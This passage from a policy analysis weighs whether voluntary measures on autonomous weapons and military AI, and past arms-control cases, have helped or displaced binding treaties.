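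Endorsing the Declaration has not visibly changed what governments want. Austria led one of its working groups and still co-sponsored the November proposal to negotiate. Singapore also endorsed it and thinks a treaty would be premature. Support for a treaty might have grown even faster without the Declaration, but if voluntary measures were replacing binding limits, support should have fallen or at least stalled, and neither is apparent.

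States that want a treaty could adopt one without the opponents, as they did with the 1997 landmine ban. Diplomats said in 2021 that a ban among countries that don't produce autonomous weapons would be of little use, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Activists point out that the landmine ban made landmines widely unacceptable. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia, which never joined. When relations get worse, states find it hard to keep a limit that their most dangerous rival rejects.

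Horowitz and Kahn, who want the REAIM summits to help militaries use AI safely, describe the CCW group's pace as "glacial". That is a stronger reason to work on testing and training in the meantime than to give up on a treaty, since the states fielding the weapons have helped slow the talks.

The CCW talks fit the replacement hypothesis better than the Declaration does. For more than a decade, governments have been able to use the talks to show that they are addressing autonomous weapons, while those opposed to limits could veto any result. Although the talks are meant to prepare limits, they can relieve the pressure for them just as a voluntary measure can. After the November decision, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that states were content "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

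### What so few cases can show

| Case | Voluntary measure | Binding result so far | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional forces in Europe | Notices and inspections from 1987 | CFE Treaty, 1990 | Change in Soviet policy |
| Biological weapons | Yearly declarations from 1987 | Verification protocol failed in 2001 | US concern about secrets and cheating |
| Ballistic missiles | Launch notices from 2002 | None | No serious negotiations to begin with |
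| Autonomous weapons | Political Declaration and REAIM texts from 2023 | None; decision due by 2028 | US and Russian opposition since at least 2018 |

Limits followed in one case out of four. This is weak evidence that confidence-building measures do more to replace limits than to prepare for them, because states tend to settle for these measures when they can't agree on anything stronger. That alone would produce a low rate.

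Confidence-building measures can appear to block later limits even when they have no effect on them, if states adopt the measures mainly where relations are bad. Suppose relations are good in ten of 30 disputes and bad in the other 20, and that the chance of a later limit is 50% when relations are good and 5% when they are bad, with or without the measures. Suppose also that states adopt the measures in 18 of the bad cases but only two of the good ones, because friendlier governments go straight to a treaty. On average, limits would then follow in about 10% of the disputes with the measures and 41% of those without.

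The CFE case has the opposite bias. Gorbachev's policies made both the Stockholm inspections and the treaty possible, so the inspections would have preceded a treaty even if they had contributed nothing to it.

The details of each case are more informative than the count. Negotiators in Europe could build on a principle of inspection that Moscow had first accepted in a confidence-building measure, and the drafters of the biological weapons protocol could start from existing forms. Both examples modestly support the step hypothesis. There is no good evidence in any of the four cases that governments dropped a limit that was within reach because they had a voluntary measure instead. The replacement hypothesis may still hold in ways that leave little evidence. For example, a minister may never ask for a treaty because a declaration has already satisfied parliament.

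On balance, confidence-building measures seem to help states write limits they already want, but seem to do little to persuade states to want limits. How much they help depends on what they contain. The Stockholm Document gave negotiators working inspections, which they could extend from exercises to tank depots. The Political Declaration and the REAIM texts provide no data on other states' systems and no right to inspect them. If Washington and Beijing decided in 2028 to cap some kind of military AI, their negotiators could use existing shared language on human control and testing, but would have to work out from scratch what to count and how to check it.
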